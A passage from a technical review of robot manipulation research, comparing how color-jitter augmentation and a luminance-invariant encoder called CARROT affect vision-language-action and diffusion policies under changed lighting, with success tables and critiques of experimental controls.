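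The random spotlights are a better guide to everyday use than the worst ones, which the search picked for the harm they did. Even under random lights, the untreated SmolVLA's gripper strayed from its normal path by an average of 12 to 19 cm in the rollouts that the light caused to fail. These are much larger errors than the near misses in RoboLight's cube stacking.

LIBERO normally renders its scenes without shadows or reflections, and the training images had none. Watanabe and colleagues switched both on for every test, including the one in normal light. In that test, the untreated model succeeded 81.2 percent of the time on Spatial and 89.4 percent on Object, with shadows that its demonstrations lacked. They ran no test without shadows, but the normal lamp's shadows can't have lowered the success rate by more than about 19 points on Spatial and 11 on Object.

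Wide jitter seems to solve the problem completely. It could rotate each training image's hue by any angle and multiply its saturation by 0 to 4 and its brightness by 0.2 to 3. The usual settings in LeRobot, the software library the researchers used, are much narrower, with hue changes of at most 18 degrees and brightness factors of 0.8 to 1.2.

Oddly, the "worst" spotlight harmed the jittered model no more than random spotlights did. Perhaps the search targeted only the untreated model, or no setting in the range harms the jittered model much.

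### Success on gray images

To find out how the jittered model did this, the researchers converted the test images to gray. It did about as well as it had in color, scoring 90.5 percent against 89.8 on Object, 80.1 against 79.4 on Spatial, and 47.8 against 50.2 on Long. The model without jitter fell to 10.0 percent on Object and to zero on the other two. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that jitter had led the model to treat color as noise and rely on shape and position.

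The gray test alone only weakly supports that conclusion. Gray images are as unfamiliar to the untreated model as scenes under a blue lamp, so its failure on them shows that unfamiliar colors disrupt it, but not that it was using color to find objects. The jittered model, by contrast, was trained on some nearly gray images. If the saturation factor was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, one training image in twenty kept less than a fifth of its color. The jittered model's success on gray images shows that it can work without color, but it may still use color when color is present.

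LIBERO can't show whether a policy ignores color, because objects in its scenes usually differ in shape or position as well. The LIBERO-Plus tests suggested that some policies also rely on memorized positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that reached for the spot where a bottle of salad dressing usually stood, even though the bottle was no longer there.

The researchers also describe the jittered model's visual encoder as degraded into a grayscale processor. This can't be literally right. They kept SmolVLA's encoder frozen during training, so it still passes on the same color information as before. The change must be in the later parts of the network, which turn the encoder's output into movements.

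### A red ball and a blue ball

The better evidence comes from two tasks on a real SO-101 arm with a third-person camera and a wrist camera. In one, the arm had to put a red ball in a black bin, which didn't require telling colors apart because there was only one ball. In the other, a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape lay on the table, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of the one-ball task and 240 of the two-ball task, covering every arrangement of the balls over four positions.

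They compared no jitter, wide jitter and a method they call ChromaGuard, which varies saturation and brightness as widely as wide jitter does but never changes hue. The table gives success rates in percent, with 95 percent Wilson intervals in brackets. Each rate comes from 40 trials with one ball or 80 with two, and the one-ball rates are uncertain by up to about 15 points.

| Model | Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
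|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | No jitter | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 (69–86) | 21.3 (14–31) |
| SmolVLA | Wide jitter | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 (38–60) | 37.5 (28–48) |
| SmolVLA | Hue unchanged | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 (88–98) | 88.8 (80–94) |
| π0.5 | No jitter | 77.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 (37–58) | 18.8 (12–29) |
| π0.5 | Wide jitter | 77.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 (30–51) | 47.5 (37–58) |
| π0.5 | Hue unchanged | 80.0 | 77.5 | 51.3 (40–62) | 55.0 (44–65) |

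With one ball, either kind of jitter gave good protection. With two balls, wide jitter lowered SmolVLA's score in ordinary light by 30 points, far more than chance would explain.

Watanabe and colleagues also report what share of the failures came from grasping the wrong ball. Converted into counts out of 80, their figures separate errors of choice from errors of movement (successes / wrong ball / other failures):

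| Model | Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | No jitter | 63 / 2 / 15 | 17 / 14 / 49 |
| SmolVLA | Wide jitter | 39 / 37 / 4 | 30 / 40 / 10 |
| SmolVLA | Hue unchanged | 76 / 0 / 4 | 71 / 2 / 7 |
| π0.5 | No jitter | 38 / 35 / 7 | 15 / 23 / 42 |
| π0.5 | Wide jitter | 32 / 38 / 10 | 38 / 37 / 5 |
| π0.5 | Hue unchanged | 41 / 39 / 0 | 44 / 33 / 3 |

With wide jitter, SmolVLA moved very well, but its choices were no better than chance. Unlike the gray test, this result shows that the model didn't use color even though color was plainly visible and the task needed it.

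SmolVLA did better with hue-preserving jitter than with none, mostly because failures other than taking the wrong ball fell from 15 to 4. Without jitter, the model had taken the wrong ball only twice in normal light, so there was almost no color confusion to reduce.

### Why full hue jitter removes the cue

Hue is an angle on the color wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Rotating an image's hues by 120 degrees turns a red ball green and a blue ball red. The instruction still specifies the red ball, but the recorded arm goes to the ball that is now green. Over thousands of such images, the word "red" stops predicting the color of the correct ball. Using jitter assumes that the altered image requires the same movement as the original, which is false here.

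A smaller rotation would not do this. Red and blue are 120 degrees apart on the hue wheel, so their jittered ranges overlap only if the jitter exceeds 60 degrees in each direction. Closer colors, such as red and orange, overlap with much less jitter.

Real lamps rarely rotate hue much, so full hue rotation prepares a policy for changes it will rarely meet. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) instead imitates a change of lamp by multiplying each color channel by its own factor. For example, a warm lamp with factors (1, 0.8, 0.5) changes a red ball from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.08, 0.05) and a blue ball from (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.16, 0.4), which moves their hues by only 2 or 3 degrees. A strongly blue lamp with factors (0.1, 0.1, 1) turns the red ball a very dark purple but leaves the blue ball bright blue, so the two still look different.

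Research in image recognition had already shown that ignoring color can reduce accuracy. Zini and colleagues trained networks on small images with several kinds of augmentation, then tested how well the learned features identified 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 30.0 percent with standard jitter, which also turned some images gray, 36.5 percent with no color augmentation and 42.8 percent with simulated lamps. On a general set of objects and animals, standard jitter was best, at 59.9 percent against 47.3 for simulated lamps. It was also slightly better on flowers when the researchers used larger images and a larger training set, possibly because petal shapes were then visible. Losing color does harm only when the remaining cues aren't enough, which is also the difference between the one-ball and two-ball tasks.

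*RoboBERT* (2025) uses color jitter to make its policy depend less on color, arguing that edges, shapes and textures carry more information about the task. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that converting every image to gray would remove all dependence on hue, but that people avoid this because many tasks need color.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Training a model to keep its answer when the input changes can also make it keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to be stable under small changes. They altered images by hand, within the guaranteed limits, until people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12 percent of these images.

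### Which part of the jitter protects

Removing color augmentation altogether can make a policy fail. *SimWeaver* (2026) trained policies in simulation and ran them on real robots. Success fell to zero on all five tasks when training left out changes in brightness, hue and similar properties. The hue changes went up to 54 degrees in either direction, a range the developers chose after measuring how much color varied between supposedly identical cameras. Because the comparison removed all the color and brightness changes together, it doesn't show that the hue changes were needed.

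Watanabe and colleagues took their own method apart on the two-ball task, with 40 trials per variant (success in percent):

| Training of SmolVLA | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Hue unchanged (80 trials) | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| Hue and saturation unchanged | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| Hue and contrast unchanged | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| Hue and sharpness unchanged | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Hue and brightness unchanged | 67.5 | 60.0 |
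| Narrower brightness and saturation ranges | 82.5 | 45.0 |

No variant took the wrong ball in normal light. Saturation changes made no measurable difference, but removing or narrowing the brightness changes did a lot of harm. Protection against a *colored* spotlight therefore seems to have come largely from varying brightness. The reason sharpness mattered so much is less clear, and with only one training run per variant, the results may partly reflect chance.

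A harder test replaced the blue object with a pink one. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard varies. With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA still succeeded in 33 of 40 trials in normal light and took the wrong object in 3. Under the spotlight it succeeded in 29 and took the wrong object in the other 11. With wide hue jitter, it succeeded in only 20 trials in normal light and took the wrong object in 15. Rotating the hue leaves the pink object paler than the red one, so the model could have used paleness to tell them apart, but it did this poorly. Hue jitter apparently weakened its use of paleness as well as hue.

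### π0.5 and the wrong ball

π0.5 took the wrong ball about half the time however the researchers had trained it. Its results therefore can't show whether hue-preserving jitter protects the use of color, because there was nothing to protect. Watanabe and colleagues suspect the model's original pretraining, since the errors occurred in normal light and without any jitter.

That observation rules out jitter as the cause but does not show that pretraining is the cause, and other results suggest that π0.5 is not generally blind to color. When Yang and colleagues sorted RoboLab's tasks by the skill they require, π0.5 succeeded in 23.8 percent of rollouts that depended on color, 23.2 percent that depended on recognizing the kind of object, and 28.0 percent overall. In *InstructMove* (2026), it failed to reach the right object 18 times, and in 15 of those cases it lifted a wrong object that shared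 a salient feature, such as color or shape, with the right one. Asked for a yellow lemon, for example, it went for a yellow lotion bottle, evidently responding to the color but not the kind of object.

The difficulty may lie in connecting the word to the movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged a scene with a red and a blue object after training. π0.5 then grasped the correct object in 70 percent of trials for "red" and 35 percent for "blue", where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper proposes that the model had tied each word to a direction of movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found a similar problem on LIBERO. After the requested object swapped places with another, π0.5 usually went to its old position and reached the object itself in only 42 of 200 rollouts.

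But the two-ball task should not have produced such a habit, because each color appeared at every position. Image size is another possible explanation. The researchers shrank the camera images to 224 by 224 pixels for π0.5 and 512 by 512 for SmolVLA, so a ball covered about a fifth as many pixels in π0.5's images. Running π0.5 on larger balls would be an easy way to test this.

### Color, brightness and shadow changed together

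The spotlight experiments do not isolate the effect of light direction, because a colored lamp changes color and shadows together. In the simulator, the lamp's height also varied, which changed the angle of the light. In the real-arm experiments, the camera's automatic exposure and white balance were on, which may have darkened or tinted the parts of the scene outside the beam. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test shadows and reflections separately. A white spotlight in the same place would have been a useful control.

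Shadows may not have been the main problem in simulation, since jitter can't imitate a new shadow, yet the jittered model did about as well under the spotlights as in normal light. This finding may not generalize. In the test with the pear and the nut, a jittered policy completed nothing under a strong side light, although the policies, tasks and lamps all differed between the two experiments.

The gray images are a cleaner test of color because the lamps and shadows stayed the same. The untreated SmolVLA's success rate on Spatial still fell from 81.2 percent to zero. A change in color alone can therefore make a policy fail, although removing all color is a more drastic change than a household lamp would cause.

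### Testing tolerance and color use together

A policy that tolerates a color shift should count as robust only if it can still use color when the task needs it. This can be checked with one extra task, run in normal and in colored light, in which the objects differ only in color. The experimenter should count wrong choices separately from missed grasps, because the success rate alone can mislead. Under the spotlight, SmolVLA succeeded on the two-ball task 37.5 percent of the time with wide jitter and 21.3 percent without it. The model with wide jitter would have looked more robust, although it was choosing at random. LIBERO-Plus reports its light scores without such a check, so a high score doesn't show whether the model still uses color.

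Policies that never receive color should also be tested on tasks that depend on it. Yang and colleagues, who built the illumination-robust diffusion policy, ran two such tasks. A policy working from uncolored 3D points succeeded in 3 of 10 trials on each, compared with 9 of 10 when color was added.

Augmentation can also vary an object's color without making color useless, provided the instruction changes to match. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) used a video generator to redraw 43 demonstrations of a real arm picking up a red cube, changing the cube to blue in both the video and the instruction. In tests that asked for a blue cube placed beside a red one, the policy trained only on the original recordings never delivered the blue cube in 21 trials, while the policy trained with the redrawn videos did so in 9. With the red cube alone, the policy trained with the redrawn videos succeeded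 in 10 of 20 trials and the other policy in 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

On another arm, where color was irrelevant to the task, Kim and colleagues took 100 demonstrations with black objects and redrew each one with the objects in seven other colors. Success with recolored objects rose from 0 to 19 of 40 trials, and success with black ones stayed about the same. The generator redraws the whole scene, so some of the gain may come from the varied backgrounds. In their tests on LIBERO-Plus, the redrawn videos did not improve performance under new lighting.

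## A diffusion policy built to ignore brightness, tested under light from the side

Wide hue jitter protected SmolVLA from colored spotlights but left it unable to choose between a red ball and a blue one. Yang and colleagues designed CARROT, a diffusion policy, to ignore brightness but keep color. Its encoder gives the same output when every pixel becomes brighter or darker by certain fixed amounts. In tests on a real arm, the researchers replaced overhead lamps with dimmer light from the sides. An ordinary diffusion policy's successes fell from 26 of 30 trials to 7, while CARROT's fell from 26 to 22.

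### Eight copies of every image

CARROT differs from Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy only in its visual encoder. The encoder makes eight copies of each camera image at different brightness levels, processes them together, and then discards the information about which copy each feature came from.

To make the copies, CARROT describes each pixel by hue, saturation and luminance, with luminance running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Adding to the luminance can push a pixel past the end of the scale. If a pixel at 0.85 is raised by 0.25 and the software clips it to 1, lowering it by 0.25 gives 0.75 instead of 0.85. An earlier image classifier, described in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024), had this problem. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that lowering an image's saturation by 0.75 and raising it again left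 an average error of 8.65 on a scale of 0 to 255. They removed nearly all of this error by wrapping the saturation scale around a circle, and CARROT does the same with luminance.

Over the first half of the circle, luminance rises from 0 to 1. Over the second half it falls back to 0. Each copy moves every pixel another eighth of the way around, which is a step of 0.25:

luminance in copy i = C(x + 0.25 × i), for i = 0 to 7

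Here x is the pixel's original luminance. C(v) equals v up to 1 and 2 − v between 1 and 2, and from 2 the cycle starts again. A pixel at 0.60 therefore has these values in the eight copies:

0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.65, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.35

If the whole image becomes darker by 0.25, the pixel starts at 0.35 and has these:

0.35, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.65, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10

At every pixel, the values are the same but have moved one place along, so the darker image produces the same eight copies in a shifted order.

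### From shifted copies to identical actions

The remaining steps preserve this shift and then remove it:

1. **Shared filters.** Each layer computes its output for copy a from all eight copies, as the sum over r of f(r) ∗ ψ(a − r), where f(r) holds the features of copy r and ∗ is ordinary image filtering. The filter ψ depends only on how far apart the two copies are on the circle. If the inputs all move one place along, so do the outputs.
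2. **Shared normalization.** The encoder rescales features by their mean and spread over all eight copies together, which don't depend on the order.
3. **Maximum.** At each image position p, it keeps only the strongest response among the copies: g(p) = max over r of f(r, p).
4. **Keypoints.** The spatial softmax turns each map g into a position, κ = Σ w(p) × p, where the weight w(p) is proportional to exp(g(p)/τ) and τ sets how strongly the largest responses dominate.

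*Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015) used the same kind of readout to focus a network on object positions. CARROT computes 32 keypoints per camera.

The maximum of eight numbers doesn't depend on their order, so the darker image gives the same g, the same keypoints and the same input to the denoiser. The policy therefore has the same probability of choosing any given action. Yang and colleagues confirmed this on frames whose luminance they had compressed to between 0.25 and 0.75. When they shifted the luminance by 0.25 in either direction, CARROT's keypoints moved by at most 0.00005, in coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image. The plain policy's keypoints typically moved by 0.23.

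### Where the guarantee ends

The result is exact only if the shift is a multiple of 0.25 and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. CARROT's keypoints drifted the most at a shift of 0.125, halfway between two steps. If an image darkens by 0.25, pixels at 0.10 and 0.20 are both clipped to 0, and reordering the copies cannot restore the difference between them.

Cotogni and Cusano (2022) explain in *Offset equivariant networks and their applications* that a uniform change in lighting multiplies each color channel by its own factor. Real dimming therefore doesn't subtract a fixed amount from every pixel. Halving the light lowers a linear value of 0.8 by 0.4 but a value of 0.2 by only 0.1. Gamma encoding changes the factor but doesn't turn the multiplication into a subtraction. Strictly speaking, even dimming every lamp in a room equally falls outside CARROT's guarantee, although a fixed shift may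 be a good approximation where most surfaces are similarly bright.

Cotogni and Cusano's networks first take the logarithm of each color channel, which turns multiplication into addition, and allow a different offset for each channel. Their guarantee therefore covers both dimmed and colored light, as long as the change is uniform. CARROT shifts only luminance, so it has no such guarantee for a colored lamp, which also changes hue and saturation.

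Neither approach covers a moved lamp, which darkens some surfaces and not others.

Outside the guarantee, Yang and colleagues prove only a limit:

change in keypoints ≤ L × Δ

Δ is the distance between the new image's eight copies and the closest reordering of the original's copies, and L is a constant for the trained network. The paper gives no value for L, so the formula can't predict how well CARROT works under a moved or colored lamp, which has to be measured with rollouts.

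### Three tests in simulation

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 30 tasks in LIBERO's Goal, Object and Spatial suites, using 50 demonstrations per task. They first ran the policies in unchanged scenes. They then darkened both camera images by 0.25, clipping at black. Finally, they used 868 lighting variants from LIBERO-Plus, in which Fei and colleagues vary the light's color, direction, highlights and shadows. The table gives success in percent, averaged over three training runs:

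| Test | Plain policy | Brightness jitter | Zero-DCE | CARROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.3 | not reported | 58.4 | 88.1 |
| Darkened by 0.25 | 44.3 | 55.1 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus lighting | 40.9 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 70.2 |

Zero-DCE is a pretrained network that brightens dark images before the plain policy receives them. It helped with dark images but spoiled well-exposed ones.

The uniform darkening suits CARROT unusually well because 0.25 is exactly one of its steps. Only the clipped pixels can explain its 9-point loss. A darkening of 0.125 would have tested the design harder, but Yang and colleagues measured only keypoint drift for such shifts, not success.

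LIBERO-Plus lighting is the better test because nobody designed it around CARROT. Under that lighting, the CARROT policy kept 80 percent of its original success rate, and the plain policy kept 47 percent. The true losses may be larger if the unchanged rollouts started from LIBERO's standard test positions, because the LIBERO-Plus rollouts started from positions in the demonstrations, which are presumably easier. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about this, giving the standard positions for the unchanged rollouts in one part and the demonstrations' positions in another.

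Fei and colleagues credited the wrist camera for some VLAs' tolerance of new light, and their five models with one lost only 6 to 15 points. The plain diffusion policy also has a wrist camera, yet it lost 46 points. It lacks a pretrained encoder, which may matter more than the camera.

CARROT also did better than the plain policy when one policy had to learn all ten tasks in a suite and choose among them by the written instruction. Under LIBERO-Plus lighting, CARROT succeeded in 63.9 percent of rollouts, compared with 19.3 percent for the plain policy.

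### Was it the design or the extra brightness levels?

The jitter in these tests was weaker than usual. Yang and colleagues chose one random luminance shift between −0.5 and 0.5 for each demonstration and applied it to every frame, whereas standard jitter draws a new change each time an image is used in training. They then trained on the original and altered demonstrations together. Only about 12 of the 50 altered demonstrations for a task would have been darker by more than 0.25.

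A fairer comparison trained the plain policy on all eight brightness shifts of every image. The researchers ran it on the Spatial suite, along with two partial versions of CARROT (success under LIBERO-Plus lighting, in percent):

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain policy | 28.0 |
| Plain policy, eight copies and maximum added only at test time | 42.1 |
| Brightness jitter | 50.8 |
| Plain policy trained on all eight shifts | 57.1 |
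| Eight copies filtered separately, then maximum | 62.3 |
| CARROT | 71.7 |

Training on all eight shifts took more than three times as long as training CARROT, and the resulting policy still scored about 15 points lower. The version that filters each copy separately has the same mathematical guarantee as CARROT. It scored 34 points higher than the plain policy, so most of the benefit probably comes from training with the copies and taking the maximum. Combining information between copies may also help, but both versions' scores varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs, so with three runs each, the 9-point difference between the two could be chance.

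Yang and colleagues trained on 10, 20 and 50 demonstrations per task in the Spatial suite, all recorded under the same light. The extra demonstrations hardly changed the plain policy's success under LIBERO-Plus lighting, and CARROT with 10 demonstrations beat the plain policy with 50. This agrees with Factor World's results on varied training. More demonstrations under the same light add new movements and object positions, but they don't show which parts of the image depend on the light.

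### How far the keypoints move

To measure how a change in lighting affects the actions, the researchers rendered the first frame of each LIBERO-Plus variant twice, once with the normal light and once with the new one. The objects and the arm were in the same places in both images, so any movement of the keypoints came from the light. The researchers call this movement keypoint drift.

They compared five methods. RetinexNet is another pretrained brightening network. Stem-OB trains the policy on images partly blurred by diffusion noise, with the aim of removing fine detail that varies with appearance. The last column divides each method's success under new light by its success in unchanged scenes:

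| Method | Keypoint drift | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 0.215 | 47% |
| Stem-OB | 0.165 | 55% |
| RetinexNet | 0.120 | 77% |
| Zero-DCE | 0.107 | 97% |
| CARROT | 0.090 | 80% |

Methods with less drift generally kept more of their success. Zero-DCE kept the most, but its success rate started at only 58.4 percent. Stable keypoints are not useful by themselves, since an encoder that always output the same 32 positions would have no drift but would never locate an object.

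Yang and colleagues describe drift as an average distance, but their formula squares the distance. If the reported figures are plain distances, the plain policy's keypoints moved by about 12 pixels in a 116-pixel image and CARROT's by about 5. If they are squared distances, the typical movements were about 27 and 17 pixels. Under either reading, the drift is large enough to misplace a gripper, because the images affect the actions only through these keypoints.

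CARROT's advantage extended beyond uniform changes in brightness. Its success rate was 70.1 percent on variants that changed intensity, 69.8 percent for direction, 69.6 percent for highlights and 69.1 percent for shadows. Jitter's was about 50 percent in every group. The groups overlap, as they do in the plain policy's results, so these figures can't be used to rank the components. CARROT's intensity figures may also contain a copying error. They match its overall results in all three suites, including the spread between training runs, while the plain policy's intensity figures differ from its overall ones.

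The wider benefit may arise because the eight copies include a negative of the image, which reverses every edge between dark and light. Moving a lamp to the other side of an object also reverses some edges, so a feature that responds to an edge in one copy might respond to the reversed edge in another. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for how the policy copes with entirely new shadow edges.

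### Replacing the overhead lamps

In the real-world test, a Franka arm had three tasks: putting a cherry in a bowl, putting a red beanbag but not a blue one in a tray, and wiping a red mark off a whiteboard without erasing a green one. Yang and colleagues recorded 40 demonstrations per task under overhead laboratory lights, then switched to two dimmer studio lamps, one on either side of the workspace.

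They disabled automatic exposure, gain and white balance and kept the exposure at 2.6 milliseconds, so the cameras could not compensate for the lighting as cameras did in Cowling's darkened room. Average luminance over the table fell by 27 percent in the fixed camera's images and 35 percent in the wrist camera's. If the cameras used a gamma of about 2.2, the fixed camera received roughly 50 percent of the original light and the wrist camera roughly 39 percent.

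Each policy had ten trials per task under each kind of light. The table gives successes under the overhead lamps, then under the side lamps:

| Policy | Cherry | Beanbag | Whiteboard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 9 → 2 | 9 → 3 | 8 → 2 | 26 → 7 |
| Stem-OB | 8 → 2 | 9 → 1 | 8 → 3 | 25 → 6 |
| Zero-DCE | 2 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 6 |
| 3D points, no color | 10 → 9 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 16 → 16 |
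| 3D points with color | 9 → 6 | 9 → 3 | 9 → 4 | 27 → 13 |
| CARROT | 9 → 7 | 9 → 8 | 8 → 7 | 26 → 22 |

Under the side lamps, the plain policy's average success rate fell from 0.87 to 0.23, and CARROT's fell from 0.87 to 0.73. The difference between the two policies under those lamps is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but CARROT's loss of four successes could be (p = 0.33). These tests account only for variation between trials. The researchers trained each policy once, so the tests can't measure how much the results would differ with another training run.

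The trials were otherwise more careful than most. Before each one, the researchers lined up the objects with an earlier camera image so that every policy started from the same arrangement. The person who judged success was not told which policy was running, but could have guessed because CARROT always went first.

The point-cloud policies follow *3D Diffusion Policy* (2024), which omits color so that a policy tolerates changes in appearance. The policy without color did equally well under both kinds of light, but in the two color tasks it mostly failed by choosing the wrong object. Adding color fixed this only under the overhead lamps.

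In the example rollouts, the plain policy usually failed differently, by moving toward the correct object, missing the grasp and continuing with an empty gripper. Jin and colleagues observed the same failure in RoboLight, where the localization error grew by up to 15 mm. The failure is also consistent with the keypoint drift.

Yang and colleagues did not run a policy trained with jitter on the real arm, although brightness jitter provided much of the protection against a spotlight in Watanabe and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether CARROT can still use brightness when a task requires it. The beanbags and markings differ in hue, which CARROT preserves. A suitable test would be to have the policy choose the darker of two gray balls. A uniform shift in brightness leaves the contrast between the balls intact, but CARROT takes its maximum separately at each position,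 so it may have to identify the darker ball by its contrast with the table.

The switch to side lamps changed both the intensity and the direction of the light, so we cannot tell how much of the plain policy's loss each change caused. CARROT's success doesn't establish that dimming caused most of it, because although CARROT's guarantee covers only brightness, in simulation it also did better under lights that changed direction. Dimming could plausibly explain a loss of this size. When Jin and colleagues halved all the light without moving any lamps, their diffusion policy kept 29 percent of its successes at stacking, close to the 27 percent the plain policy kept here, though the tasks and lamps were different. Two more conditions on the Franka arm would help separate the effects: overhead lamps dimmed until the images were as dark as under the side lamps, and side lamps turned up until the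 images were as bright as before the switch.
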